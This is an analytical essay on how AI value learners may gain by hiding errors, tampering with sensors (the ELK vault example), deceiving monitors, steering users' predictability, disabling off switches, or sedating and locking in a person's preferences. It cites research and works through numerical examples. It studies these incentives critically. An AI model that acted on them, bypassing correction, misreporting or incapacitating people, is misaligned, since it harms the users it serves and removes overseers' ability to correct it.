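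An agent may also interfere to find out what someone wants. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the agent must later choose for her between one of these and a computer with graphics processors. If the agent makes one of the two look as if it has graphics processors, her choice will reveal which kind she prefers. The agent is then inventing an option as well as hiding one. It doesn't need to do this if she can tell it her preference.

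The last reason is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues describe someone choosing between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. The example assumes that she is more likely to choose correctly when the difference in value seems larger. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4, chooses it about 98% of the time, and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she almost always chooses correctly when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and her average falls to 3.86. The agent should therefore give her the summary rather than the manual. Better communication between them would not change this, because neither knows anything the other doesn't.

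The difference is small and depends on that model of human error. Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. She could see half of each product's value, and the agent could see the other half for some products. When she chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding four of the five, which made the choice for her. As she chose more carefully, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. They did not test any of this on real people.

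A learner may also have reason to withhold information when a third party would see it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers an AI whose advice reaches both an attacker and a defender. It proves that in some games, revealing part of what the AI knows helps the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker, while revealing everything does not achieve this.

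A ban on withholding information would therefore also prevent helpful omissions. An assistant helps Ruth when it shows her the three walking frames that fit through her doors and leaves out forty that do not. But a shortened list of invitations would look much the same to her, and she would need to know the rule behind each list to tell them apart. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they withhold something and let them override it.

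### The guarded vault

In these examples, the person judges what she sees after the agent has acted. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, imagine people judging an agent's plans before it acts. An AI controls a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. For any plan, a trained model predicts what the security camera would show. People judge these predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos they would like.

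Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop the thief, while another might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and both videos would show a diamond still in place. The AI could choose the second plan without any intent to deceive, because it selects plans by how their videos look. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues think it is dangerous to rely on extra sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

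To predict what the camera in the vault will show after the AI has tampered with it, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. People could therefore train another component, the "reporter", to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

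Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that. In simple cases people believe the truth, so the two give the same answers. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator does better because it reproduces them. In complicated cases it will report that the diamond is safe whenever the video would convince a person, and the AI will have the same reason to tamper as before.

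The report describes this as possible but does not estimate how likely it is. A later experiment gives some grounds for hope. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes language models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple statistical tests on the models' internal activity, called probes, could usually recover the correct answer even when the output was wrong. But the researchers had created these errors themselves and knew what triggered them. If a plan fooled every human judge, there would be no reliable answers to check a probe against.

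### Who judges that the person was informed

Designers might respond by having the learner aim for what a person would choose if she were informed. If they could specify that choice correctly, the learner would gain nothing by hiding errors, because an informed Ruth would approve of 70% of the renewals whatever appeared on her screen. But during training, someone has to judge whether she was informed.

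Suppose the assistant asks Ruth after each job whether she knows everything she needs to know, and she says yes unless something seems to be missing. Both the honest assistant and the one that hides errors pass this test every time. The honest one still gets 70% approval and the other still gets 100%, so the test doesn't reduce the advantage of hiding errors.

If the assistant decides which facts matter, it could class the evening invitations as clutter, or decide that she most needs the worst figures on hips. Even an assistant with the right goal might conclude that she chooses better with less detail. Designers could leave these decisions to an assistant that had learned her values correctly, but they wanted her informed approval partly as evidence that it had learned them correctly.

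In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to answer questions by searching. The models also had access to a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. Before training, they used the tool on fewer than 1% of questions. After ordinary training for correct answers, they used it on almost all of them, and in about 5% to 15% of cases they presented the result as an ordinary search. The researchers write that such training drives deception close to 100% in all their tasks, but their own figures show that deception fell in two of the three models in a role-playing test.

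Li and colleagues then added a second model, a monitor, which read the whole record and earned reward for exposing deception. They kept training the monitor as the agents changed, and the agents almost stopped using the forbidden tool. Fixed monitors were less reliable because agents found ways of cheating that the monitors missed. The method needs a verifier to check the monitor's accusations, and its mathematical guarantee holds only if the verifier's errors are small and the penalties are large enough. The method also assumes that the record is true, so in the vault example, a reviewer who relied on the doctored camera would be deceived like everyone else.

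An agent may also adjust its honesty to what it thinks the reviewer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of a model that hold opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards honesty or finishing the task. In one test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. Beliefs about the grader strongly affected how often a version from late in training falsified the reports, but had only a small effect on a version from early in training. If a model like this believed that its reviewer checked for omissions but not for misleading emphasis, it might avoid omissions but still mislead people through emphasis.

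The remaining possibility is to ask Ruth later, when she has seen the results. This would help because even with a full record of what an assistant did, someone may misjudge what will follow from it. *RLHS* (2025) points out that Lang and colleagues consider only how well the person is served during the interaction, and leave out what her decisions lead to afterwards. Ruth will find out about a failed renewal when her tablets run out, but she may never find out about an invitation. And by September the assistant will have had all summer to influence how she looks back on it.

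Ruth's daughter could compare the assistant's list of calls with the telephone company's records, which the assistant does not control. She would find the calls that the assistant never passed on, but she would not learn that it had waited until Ruth was tired before mentioning the others.

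## Why a predictor may make people more predictable

The assistant that hid failed renewals benefited because Ruth approved of what she saw. An assistant can also have a reason to influence her if its designers reward it only for predicting her choices.

Predicting a choice is different from satisfying it, but the two are easy to confuse because a value learner has to predict what people will choose in order to provide it. Suppose Ruth asks every morning to walk to the shops, and her assistant cannot arrange this. The assistant fails every day if it is scored on satisfying her, but succeeds every day if it is scored on predicting her. Now suppose she picks between tomato and leek soup on a whim, and the cupboard is full of both. The assistant can always give her the soup she picks, but it predicts her choice wrongly about half the time. An assistant scored on satisfaction therefore gains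 if she comes to want what it can supply, whereas one scored on prediction gains if she comes to want the same thing every day, even if she cannot have it.

### What a settled habit is worth

Designers often score predictions by log loss. The predictor gives each option a probability, and its loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the option the person then took. The loss is 0 if the predictor was certain of that option, and it grows as p falls.

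Suppose Ruth goes out on 60% of afternoons and the assistant knows this but nothing else that would help. Its expected loss is

−0.6 × ln(0.6) − 0.4 × ln(0.4) = 0.67

| Ruth's afternoons | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| She goes out 60% of the time | 0.67 |
| She goes out 95% of the time | 0.20 |
| She goes out 5% of the time | 0.20 |
| She can no longer choose, and always stays in | 0 |

The assistant could reach the second row by booking a taxi for every afternoon, so that going out becomes a habit. It could reach the third by no longer mentioning anything she might go out for. Both reduce its loss equally, because the loss doesn't favor her going out or staying in. Sedating her reduces the loss further, although the assistant may also have other reasons to incapacitate her.

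The predictor could also reduce its loss by predicting her better, without influencing her. If it had wrongly put the chance of her going out at 80%, its expected loss would have been 0.78, and learning the true figure would bring this down to 0.67. If it then learned that she goes out exactly when the weather is dry, and had a perfect forecast, its loss would fall to 0. As it learns more, more of its remaining loss comes from whims and changes of mind that it could not have predicted from the available evidence. Influencing her can then reduce the loss by less than before, but it becomes the only way to reduce it further.

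### When accuracy rewards influence

Suppose designers train a program on part of Ruth's diary from last year and test it on the rest. Its predictions can't change what the diary says, so it can improve its score only by predicting better. But if an assistant uses the program's forecasts to decide whether to offer Ruth a taxi, those forecasts affect what she does, and some may make her easier to predict next week. The program's training or planning will favor forecasts for having this effect only if it gives them credit for next week's easier predictions.

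Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. In their example, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can do better by predicting more skilfully or by making its users easier to predict. They say that an incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learning method would find that behaviour given enough capacity and training. An incentive can be present but hidden, for instance when each prediction is scored alone and the training method never connects it with later ones. Changing the training method can then reveal the incentive, even if the score stays the same.

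Influence of this kind is not always harmful. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of a collision and so changes its own data by preventing crashes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes needing an accurate prediction from wanting to influence the outcome, and notes that people may predict an illness in order to prevent it. Rewarding accuracy alone discourages such warnings. An assistant that expects Ruth to trip on the back step makes its prediction less accurate if it warns her and she steps over it.

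### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of predictions that affect the outcomes they predict, which it calls *performative*. In its opening example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest expected loss on a fixed distribution of cases. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with one, D(θ), that depends on the model's own parameters, θ. A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the cases that arise once people use it. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the cases that arise from its own use, so retraining on those cases leaves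 it unchanged.

Their example of a biased coin shows how the stable and optimal models differ. People come in two types, x = 1 and x = −1. The model forecasts a probability of ½ + θx that a person will do something, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is how far people lean without the forecast and ε is how strongly the forecast moves them. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

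Suppose μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.25. People of the first type would then go out 60% of the time if the forecast had no effect on them.

| Model | Forecast | What people then do | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before anyone saw a forecast | 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| Optimal | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

The optimal model exaggerates, forecasting 70% when the true rate is 65%. The exaggeration makes people's behaviour more regular, which reduces the model's error by more than the false forecast adds. For people of the other type, it forecasts 30% when the true rate is 35%, so the model drives the two types further apart. The differences in error are small here because the forecast has only a moderate effect on people.

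Retraining alone doesn't lead to the optimal model. The first model forecasts 60% and the outcome is 62.5%, the next forecasts 62.5% and the outcome is 63.1%, and the series settles at 63.3%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and people do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains why finding the optimum is harder. To be stable, a model only has to do well on the data it produced, but to know that it is optimal, someone must also know how other models would do on the data they would have produced. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining settles on the worst model, the one with the highest performative risk.

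A company that retrains its recommender every night may therefore change people, as the shift from 60% to 63.3% shows, without necessarily searching for ways to make them predictable. An incentive to steer people arises when something in the system compares models, or courses of action, by their results. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as the search for algorithms that produce models that work well on the distribution they themselves induce. That is a sensible aim for traffic forecasts, but a model that had narrowed people's lives could also meet it.

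A predictor's high accuracy does not indicate which of these has happened. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes.

### Testing whether learning algorithms exploit the shifts they cause

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests to find out which training methods lead a system to exploit its own influence when its designers did not intend it to. In each test, a system can accept a worse result now in exchange for an easier task later. It passes if it ignores this opportunity.

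In the prediction test, the system predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. If it doesn't try to influence the numbers, its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The system can trigger this by predicting just over 0.5, which adds about 0.25 to its expected loss on the first number.

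The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects earns −½ per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The designers tell the agent to care only about the current round, so it should defect. An agent that cooperates is giving up reward now to make later rounds easier, which the designers do not want.

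Systems trained by ordinary methods passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system together. It periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best-performing fifth, and randomly changes the settings that control their learning. Systems trained in large populations often failed, even though the scoring rule stayed the same. A copy that happens to make its own future easier will score better later, and the selection step then spreads it through the population without any copy having to plan for this. A company that runs several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best figures may select in much the same way.

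Failures occurred even when selection took place after every step, so that an investment had no time to pay off before the next selection. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the training was also picking up a correlation. Cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too. They checked this without selection between copies, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, which shows that designing an agent to count only the current reward does not guarantee that it will behave that way.

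A proposed remedy, "context swapping", moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets any later benefit of its actions. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, though cooperation still sometimes reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step.

They also simulated a news recommender that tries to predict which article a user will click. In the simulation, showing someone an article always increases her interest in its topic, and users return more or less often depending on how much they like the top article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. A service can thus make its audience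 more predictable by losing the users whose clicks are hard to predict, even if it changes no one's interests.

The recommenders trained in populations caused less change than the ordinary ones at accuracies below 60%, and more only above that level. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong systems can exploit the incentive. Context swapping did not work well here. They stress that they built the users' susceptibility into the simulation, so it shows that a training method can increase such shifts but provides little evidence about how susceptible real readers are.

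### Russell's claim about social media

Russell claims in *Human Compatible* that something like this has already happened. He argues that the best way for a social media algorithm to get clicks is to change users' preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict, since it can then show them items they are likely to click on. People with more extreme political views, he adds, tend to be more predictable in this way. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes his explanation that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind "in order to maximise its own reward".

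A system rewarded for clicks, unlike one rewarded for accuracy, gets more reward from some choices than from others. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but produces no reward. Predictability helps when a person will click on something but it is uncertain what. If she wants politics on 60% of visits and cooking on the rest, and clicks only on what she wants at the time, showing her politics every time gets 60 clicks in 100 visits. If she comes to want politics on 95% of visits, it gets 95.

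Ashton and Franklin describe how recommenders can make people more predictable without any planning. Recommenders tend to favour items that are already popular, and people come to like what they see often, so a narrow selection makes users more alike and easier to predict. They say this result is often unintended but favourable to the system's owners. These mechanisms are plausible, but they do not show how large the effect is. It might be tiny compared with what a recommender gains by learning what people already like.

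There is now good evidence that a feed can change people's views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users in the United States to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made political attitudes more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index and led people to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it, partly because they kept following the accounts it had led them to.

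But the experiment found no significant effect on partisanship or on hostility between supporters of the two parties, which is some evidence against Russell's suggestion that algorithms drive people to extremes. Seven weeks may be too short for such an effect to appear. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure whether users became easier to predict, and the shift they found could have come from what the algorithm promoted, even if the algorithm gained nothing from the shift.

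Evidence on how recommenders affect the variety of what people consume is mixed. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender, while the other received every improvement as engineers released it. The improvements raised the number of different titles each person played by 1.2% and made viewing across the service 1.2% less concentrated on the same titles. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which also uses Netflix data, estimates that random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and hardly increase diversity. An earlier field experiment on Spotify, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found that personalised podcast recommendations increased listening but made it less diverse. They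 also seemed to affect what people played from parts of the app that the experiment had not changed.

The Netflix results count against the simple claim that better algorithms steadily narrow what people watch. However, Netflix employees wrote the whole paper on the 2026 experiment, and varied viewing can still be predictable. For example, someone who plays whatever new title is at the top of the screen each night watches many different titles but is very easy to predict. In the same experiment, the share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5%. That could mean that the recommender had become better at finding what people wanted, or that people had become more willing to watch whatever it recommended.

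Click records cannot settle this either. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that once a recommender learns that someone prefers one item, it shows that item more often, so the data become skewed toward it even if her preferences never change. Recommendations that do change what people choose may do so by informing them. In a field experiment on a film recommendation site, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) found that recommendations worked more by giving people information about how much they would like a film than by bringing it to their attention.

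One part of Russell's claim therefore has support, since a feed can shift people's attitudes and the shift can last. None of these field studies tested whether users became more predictable, or whether a system changed them because this improved its score. A direct test of predictability would randomly assign people to different recommenders for some months, then offer everyone the same set of options with no recommendations. If an outside model, given the same amount of data about each person, predicted one group's choices better than another's, that group would have become more predictable.

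### The choice that nobody observes

A value learner that aims at counterfactual choice has to predict what a person would have chosen if the learner had not acted. Nobody sees that choice, because the learner did act. Designers can compare its predictions only with what the person actually chose, which the learner can affect.

Suppose the assistant predicts in March that Ruth, left to herself, would be taking a weekly taxi to her friend's house by September. If she does, the prediction looks correct. The assistant may have understood her, or it may have created the habit by booking taxis for her all summer. Ashton and Franklin similarly argue that nobody can tell whether a recommender is doing a very good job or has altered its users' preferences to fit.

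The assistant can also avoid being wrong by never offering Ruth the choices it would predict incorrectly. If it never passes on an invitation, for example, it never makes a wrong prediction about whether she would accept. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by promoting clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and viewers went on using the platform more for weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had rarely shown some users videos related to celebrities, so it had little evidence of how much those users liked them. Their responses to the campaign provided that evidence, and the recommender began to show them more of these videos. Luo and colleagues call the ordinary feedback "self-censoring",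 because a system that underestimates someone's interest in a subject seldom shows it to them, and so seldom gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. Its predictions about the videos it does show may still be quite accurate.

Designers could try to estimate what Ruth would have chosen without her assistant. They could study similar people who have no assistant, and if they scored the predictor only on those people, influencing Ruth would not improve its score. But this would show what people like Ruth tend to do, and she may be unusual. They could instead switch her assistant off on randomly chosen days. But in the experiment on X, people who stopped using the algorithm did not go back to being like people who had never used it. Ruth's choices on a day without the assistant in August may likewise still be affected by having used it since March.

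Idealised choice has the same difficulty, since nobody observes what she would choose with full information and unlimited time. The designers might settle for scoring the assistant only on days when her actual choice seems free, leaving out any day on which she was sedated or confused. The assistant could then no longer get a perfect score by keeping her permanently sedated, but it could still improve its score by sedating her on days when she is hard to predict. Suppose that on half of all days there is a 95% chance that she will do what she usually does, and on the other half she is undecided and the chance is 60%. The assistant's average loss is then 0.44. If it sedates her on the undecided days, those days no longer count and its average loss falls to 0.20.

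## When a learner has reason to incapacitate people

An assistant that sedates Ruth on her undecided days prevents her choices instead of steering them. An agent might do this to improve its prediction scores, but a value learner can have at least four other reasons. It may expect her to correct it wrongly. It may do better if she keeps the preferences it has already learned. She may be easier to satisfy once she cannot object. Finally, the agent's goal may not depend on whether she stays well.

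### What an incapacitated person loses

Doctors commonly judge whether a patient can consent to treatment by checking four abilities, which Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso described in 1988. The patient must understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to her, reason about the options, and express a choice. Ruth would fail the appreciation test if she could explain that a second dose makes people drowsy but did not realize that she was the one taking it.

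The test of capacity applies to one decision at a time, so someone may have the capacity to choose her lunch but not her medicines. The test is about how she decides, not whether her doctor agrees, so a patient who refuses good advice may have full capacity. She may also pass the test but be unable to act on her choice, because she is locked in or nobody will carry out her instructions. A definition of incapacitation therefore also has to cover losing the ability to act.

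A manipulated person still chooses, though for reasons someone has corrupted, while an incapacitated person cannot choose or cannot carry out her choice. An agent can do both to the same person. When the assistant held back invitations until the evening, it manipulated Ruth by exploiting tiredness it had not caused. If it had also worn her out during the day, it would have partly incapacitated her too.

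| Condition | What the person loses | When it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Some of her ability to reason and resist pressure | After rest |
| Dependence | The ability to act without the agent | Slowly, with practice or other help |
| Confinement | The ability to act on most choices, and sometimes to communicate them | On release, though not always fully |
| Sedation | Understanding, appreciation and reasoning, and in heavy doses the ability to express a choice | When the drug wears off |
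| Death | Everything | Never |

The order is only rough, because a night of heavy sedation incapacitates a person more than a week indoors does, but for less time.

Dependence is the hardest of these to recognise, because the person may still be thinking clearly. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that an agent could obey every instruction to shut down and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If switching it off would do a person serious harm, she would be right to leave it running. For example, if only the assistant knows which tablets Ruth takes and when, she may wish she could get rid of it and still be right to keep it. To keep the person in control, Carey and Everitt require the agent to be "cautious", meaning that shutting it down must not be expected to leave her below a neutral level of wellbeing.

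### Corrections that the agent expects to be wrong

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the act and wait for her to allow it or switch the agent off. The agent tries to maximise the value of the result to her but is unsure what that value is. If the act does not happen, the value is 0.

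Suppose the act is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If she always knows whether the act is good, deferring to her yields 10 when it is good and 0 when it is bad, or 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent with this goal never loses by deferring to a perfect judge, and that it gains if it thinks the act could be either good or bad. It gains because it learns from her decision whether the act is good, which it could not learn from being disabled by an accident such as a lightning strike.

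But people make mistakes, and an agent may be more confident than this one. Suppose the person judges correctly 90% of the time, and the agent is 95% sure that the act is good. Acting is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, while deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45.

| Agent's confidence that the act is good | Person's accuracy | Act at once | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | −2 | 6 |
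| 60% | 90% | −2 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 100% | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 90% | 8.5 | 8.45 |
| 95% | 70% | 8.5 | 6.35 |

In the fourth row, the agent does slightly better without her. There is a 4.5% chance that her veto would stop a bad act and a 9.5% chance that it would stop a good one. If the agent asked her and she refused, it would still be about 68% sure that the act was good, and going ahead would have an expected value of about 0.36.

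If the judge is right 90% of the time, the agent gains by bypassing her once its confidence exceeds about 95%, and that threshold falls to 82% if she is right only 70% of the time. An assistant that has already made Ruth drowsy therefore has less reason to consult her about the next dose, and its low estimate of her reliability will be accurate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for an agent whose beliefs about the act's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

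Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here *s* is how fast, on average, the chance that she allows the act rises with its value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is unsure and her decisions track what is good for her. The second is what the agent would expect to lose if her interventions were unrelated to the act's value. Designers could make an agent defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful, especially if it had many acts to choose from.

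Sometimes an agent should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to offer the toddler an off switch. Their reason is the toddler's limited ability to reason, and they say it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. But the agent has to estimate how well a person reasons, and it may treat disagreement as evidence of poor reasoning. An agent that is 95% sure it is right will think a person's refusal is probably mistaken. If it then lowers its estimate of the person's accuracy, it will consult them less, although the refusal may have been right. Doctors are supposed to avoid inferring poor reasoning from disagreement when they assess a patient's capacity.

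The argument also depends on the agent's confidence being justified. If the evidence supports only 60% confidence, an agent that is wrongly 95% confident will act and get −2 on average, when deferring to the same person would have yielded an average of 4.6.

### Hearing an answer and ignoring it

A very small chance of error can make an agent stop deferring. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. But her answer might mislead Rob because he mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

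Neth distinguishes learning what someone thinks from deferring to it. An agent can have a reason to let people speak without having a reason to do what they say. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40, while listening to her and then choosing is worth 40, because Rob will book no matter what she says.

Some agents may have no reason to listen to people. Neth notes that the usual proof that free information is worth having assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. An agent designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence that could mislead it. An agent that is unsure how it will revise its beliefs may do the same, and exact revision is too hard to compute in many realistic cases. These arguments don't show how often agents would fail to defer, but Neth argues that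 misleading signals are too common to assume that such failures would be very rare, and that a single failure could be catastrophic if the act is irreversible.

Deferring can be worse even when nobody makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who wants an agent to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version its code is compatible with. The four combinations are equally likely.

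| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human should refuse when she has version 1.0 and agree when she has version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The two do better, averaging 1.75, if the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. This is because the older code does little harm on the wrong computer, and if the agent asked, she would refuse it even on the right one.

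Telling the person more can make the agent consult her less. In a variant from Garber and colleagues, a person who sees the full version number instead of just its first digit gets a payoff of 4/3 instead of 1, but the best agent asks her less often. They also prove that if the agent can tell her everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which it always defers, and that if she can tell the agent everything she has observed, there is a best plan in which it never defers. By the payoffs in these games, the person benefits when the agent bypasses her. Garber and colleagues warn that such payoffs may leave out part of what people care about, and being consulted could easily be part of what is missing.

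### When the agent has nothing more to learn

An agent that already knows everything a person could tell it doesn't need her decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the off switch is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. If the agent had other sources, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the second row of the earlier table, deferring is worth 4.6, but an agent that could find out for certain whether the act was good and then decide alone would get 6.

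Critics of assistance games, including Yudkowsky, call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an agent that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, but a programmer lunges for the off switch, so it rules those out. If it guesses between the other two, it has an even chance of being right. Letting itself be switched off might be better than guessing, if what people do next is worth at least half as much to the agent as a correct guess. But it does better still if it refuses, finds out which one people want, and makes that. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything more.

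By the same logic, the agent has reason to keep Ruth able to answer while it still needs her answers. Once nothing she could say would change its plans, it no longer has that reason, but she can still interfere with them.

In an exchange printed in the post, Russell objected that an agent could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had ruled out the alternatives at the start. He said an agent with a wide enough range of theories would act cautiously and ask permission. Waiting and watching is also an act, so the agent should ask permission for that too unless it is sure to be harmless. He added that if the agent's goal were 0.1% away from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long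 before it is certain. He also claimed that any learning rule people now know how to write would leave the agent aiming at something far from human values.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty about what people want gives an agent only a temporary reason to defer to them. His further claim, that the agent would settle on something terrible, needs separate support, and the exchange provides little.

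### From overruling a person to incapacitating her

An agent that gains by bypassing a person does not necessarily gain by harming her. In the off-switch game, it can bypass her by disabling the switch. An agent that values what she values will count the harm of incapacitating her as a loss. Bypassing the 90% judge gains only 0.05 per decision. If losing her faculties made Ruth worse off by 1,000 on the same scale, the agent would need 20,000 such decisions to make up for it, and any gentler way of bypassing her would still be better.

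The argument from mistaken corrections therefore gives an agent a reason to incapacitate someone only if gentler measures fail and the agent expects the person's interference to do more harm than incapacitating them would. Gentler measures might fail because Ruth, for instance, can still ring her daughter and have the assistant removed. The agent might expect interference to be more harmful either because the stakes are high or because it undervalues the person's faculties. If the assistant expects Ruth to give up a heart medicine against her doctor's advice, it might judge that keeping her drowsy for a few weeks would do less harm. People who care for frail relatives sometimes reason in the same way, and they are sometimes right about the medicine.

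### Preferences that the agent has already learned

An agent can also gain if a person is unable to change her mind. Suppose Ruth's assistant serves the preference it recorded in March, when she wanted to walk to the shops again. Nothing she says later can change this target, but she can still obstruct it. If she loses heart in June, she may cancel the physiotherapist. The assistant would serve her March preference better if she could not act on her change of mind. Holding someone to preferences she would otherwise have revised is known as lock-in.

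In March, Ruth asked only to be nagged. An assistant that considered everything she wanted then would find nothing in those wishes to support drugging her in June. The argument applies to an assistant that recorded only her goal of walking.

An agent that serves whatever Ruth wants at the moment has a different reason to stop her preferences from changing, because it has to learn her new preferences after each change. Suppose she changes her mind every four weeks, and the assistant satisfies her only half as well for the first week after each change. It loses an eighth of its possible score, so it can gain at most that much by stopping the changes. An assistant that learned in a day would lose less than 2%. This motive gets weaker as agents learn faster, while the motive to stop corrections can get stronger as they grow more confident.

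Designers also have to tell the agent what to do when a person can no longer choose. An obvious rule, taken from medicine, is to follow the instructions she gave while she still had capacity. This is reasonable if the agent has no influence over when she loses it. But suppose that on Monday Ruth wants her groceries delivered, and the assistant expects that by Friday she will want to walk to the shops. If her last clear instruction stands, the assistant does better if she loses capacity before Friday. Like the child who chose which parent to ask, it gains by choosing which of two existing answers will count, without having to persuade her of anything.

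### A person who cannot object

How much an agent gains when a person makes fewer requests depends on how its designers count those requests. Suppose Ruth makes twelve requests a day when she is alert, and the assistant meets nine of them. When it sedates her, she makes three, and it meets all three.

| What the designers count | Alert | Sedated | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests met | 75% | 100% | Undefined |
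| Requests met minus requests refused | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Requests refused, as a loss | −3 | 0 | 0 |

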